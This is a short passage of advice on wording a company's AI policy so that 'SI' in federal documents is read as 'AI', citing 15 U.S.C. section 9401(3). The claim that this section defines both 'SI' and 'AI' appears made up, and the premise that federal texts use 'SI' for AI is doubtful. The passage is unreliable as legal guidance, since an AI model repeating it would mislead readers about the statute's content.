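A company can prevent most of this with one sentence in its AI policy. The sentence would state that "SI" in federal documents means the same as "AI" in the policy, and cite section 9401(3) of title 15, which currently defines both terms. The company should reserve "superintelligence" for systems beyond human ability and define it separately. If Congress adopts a new definition, the company's lawyers will have to revise that sentence, but they will not need to change the inventory, the permissions or the spending limits.
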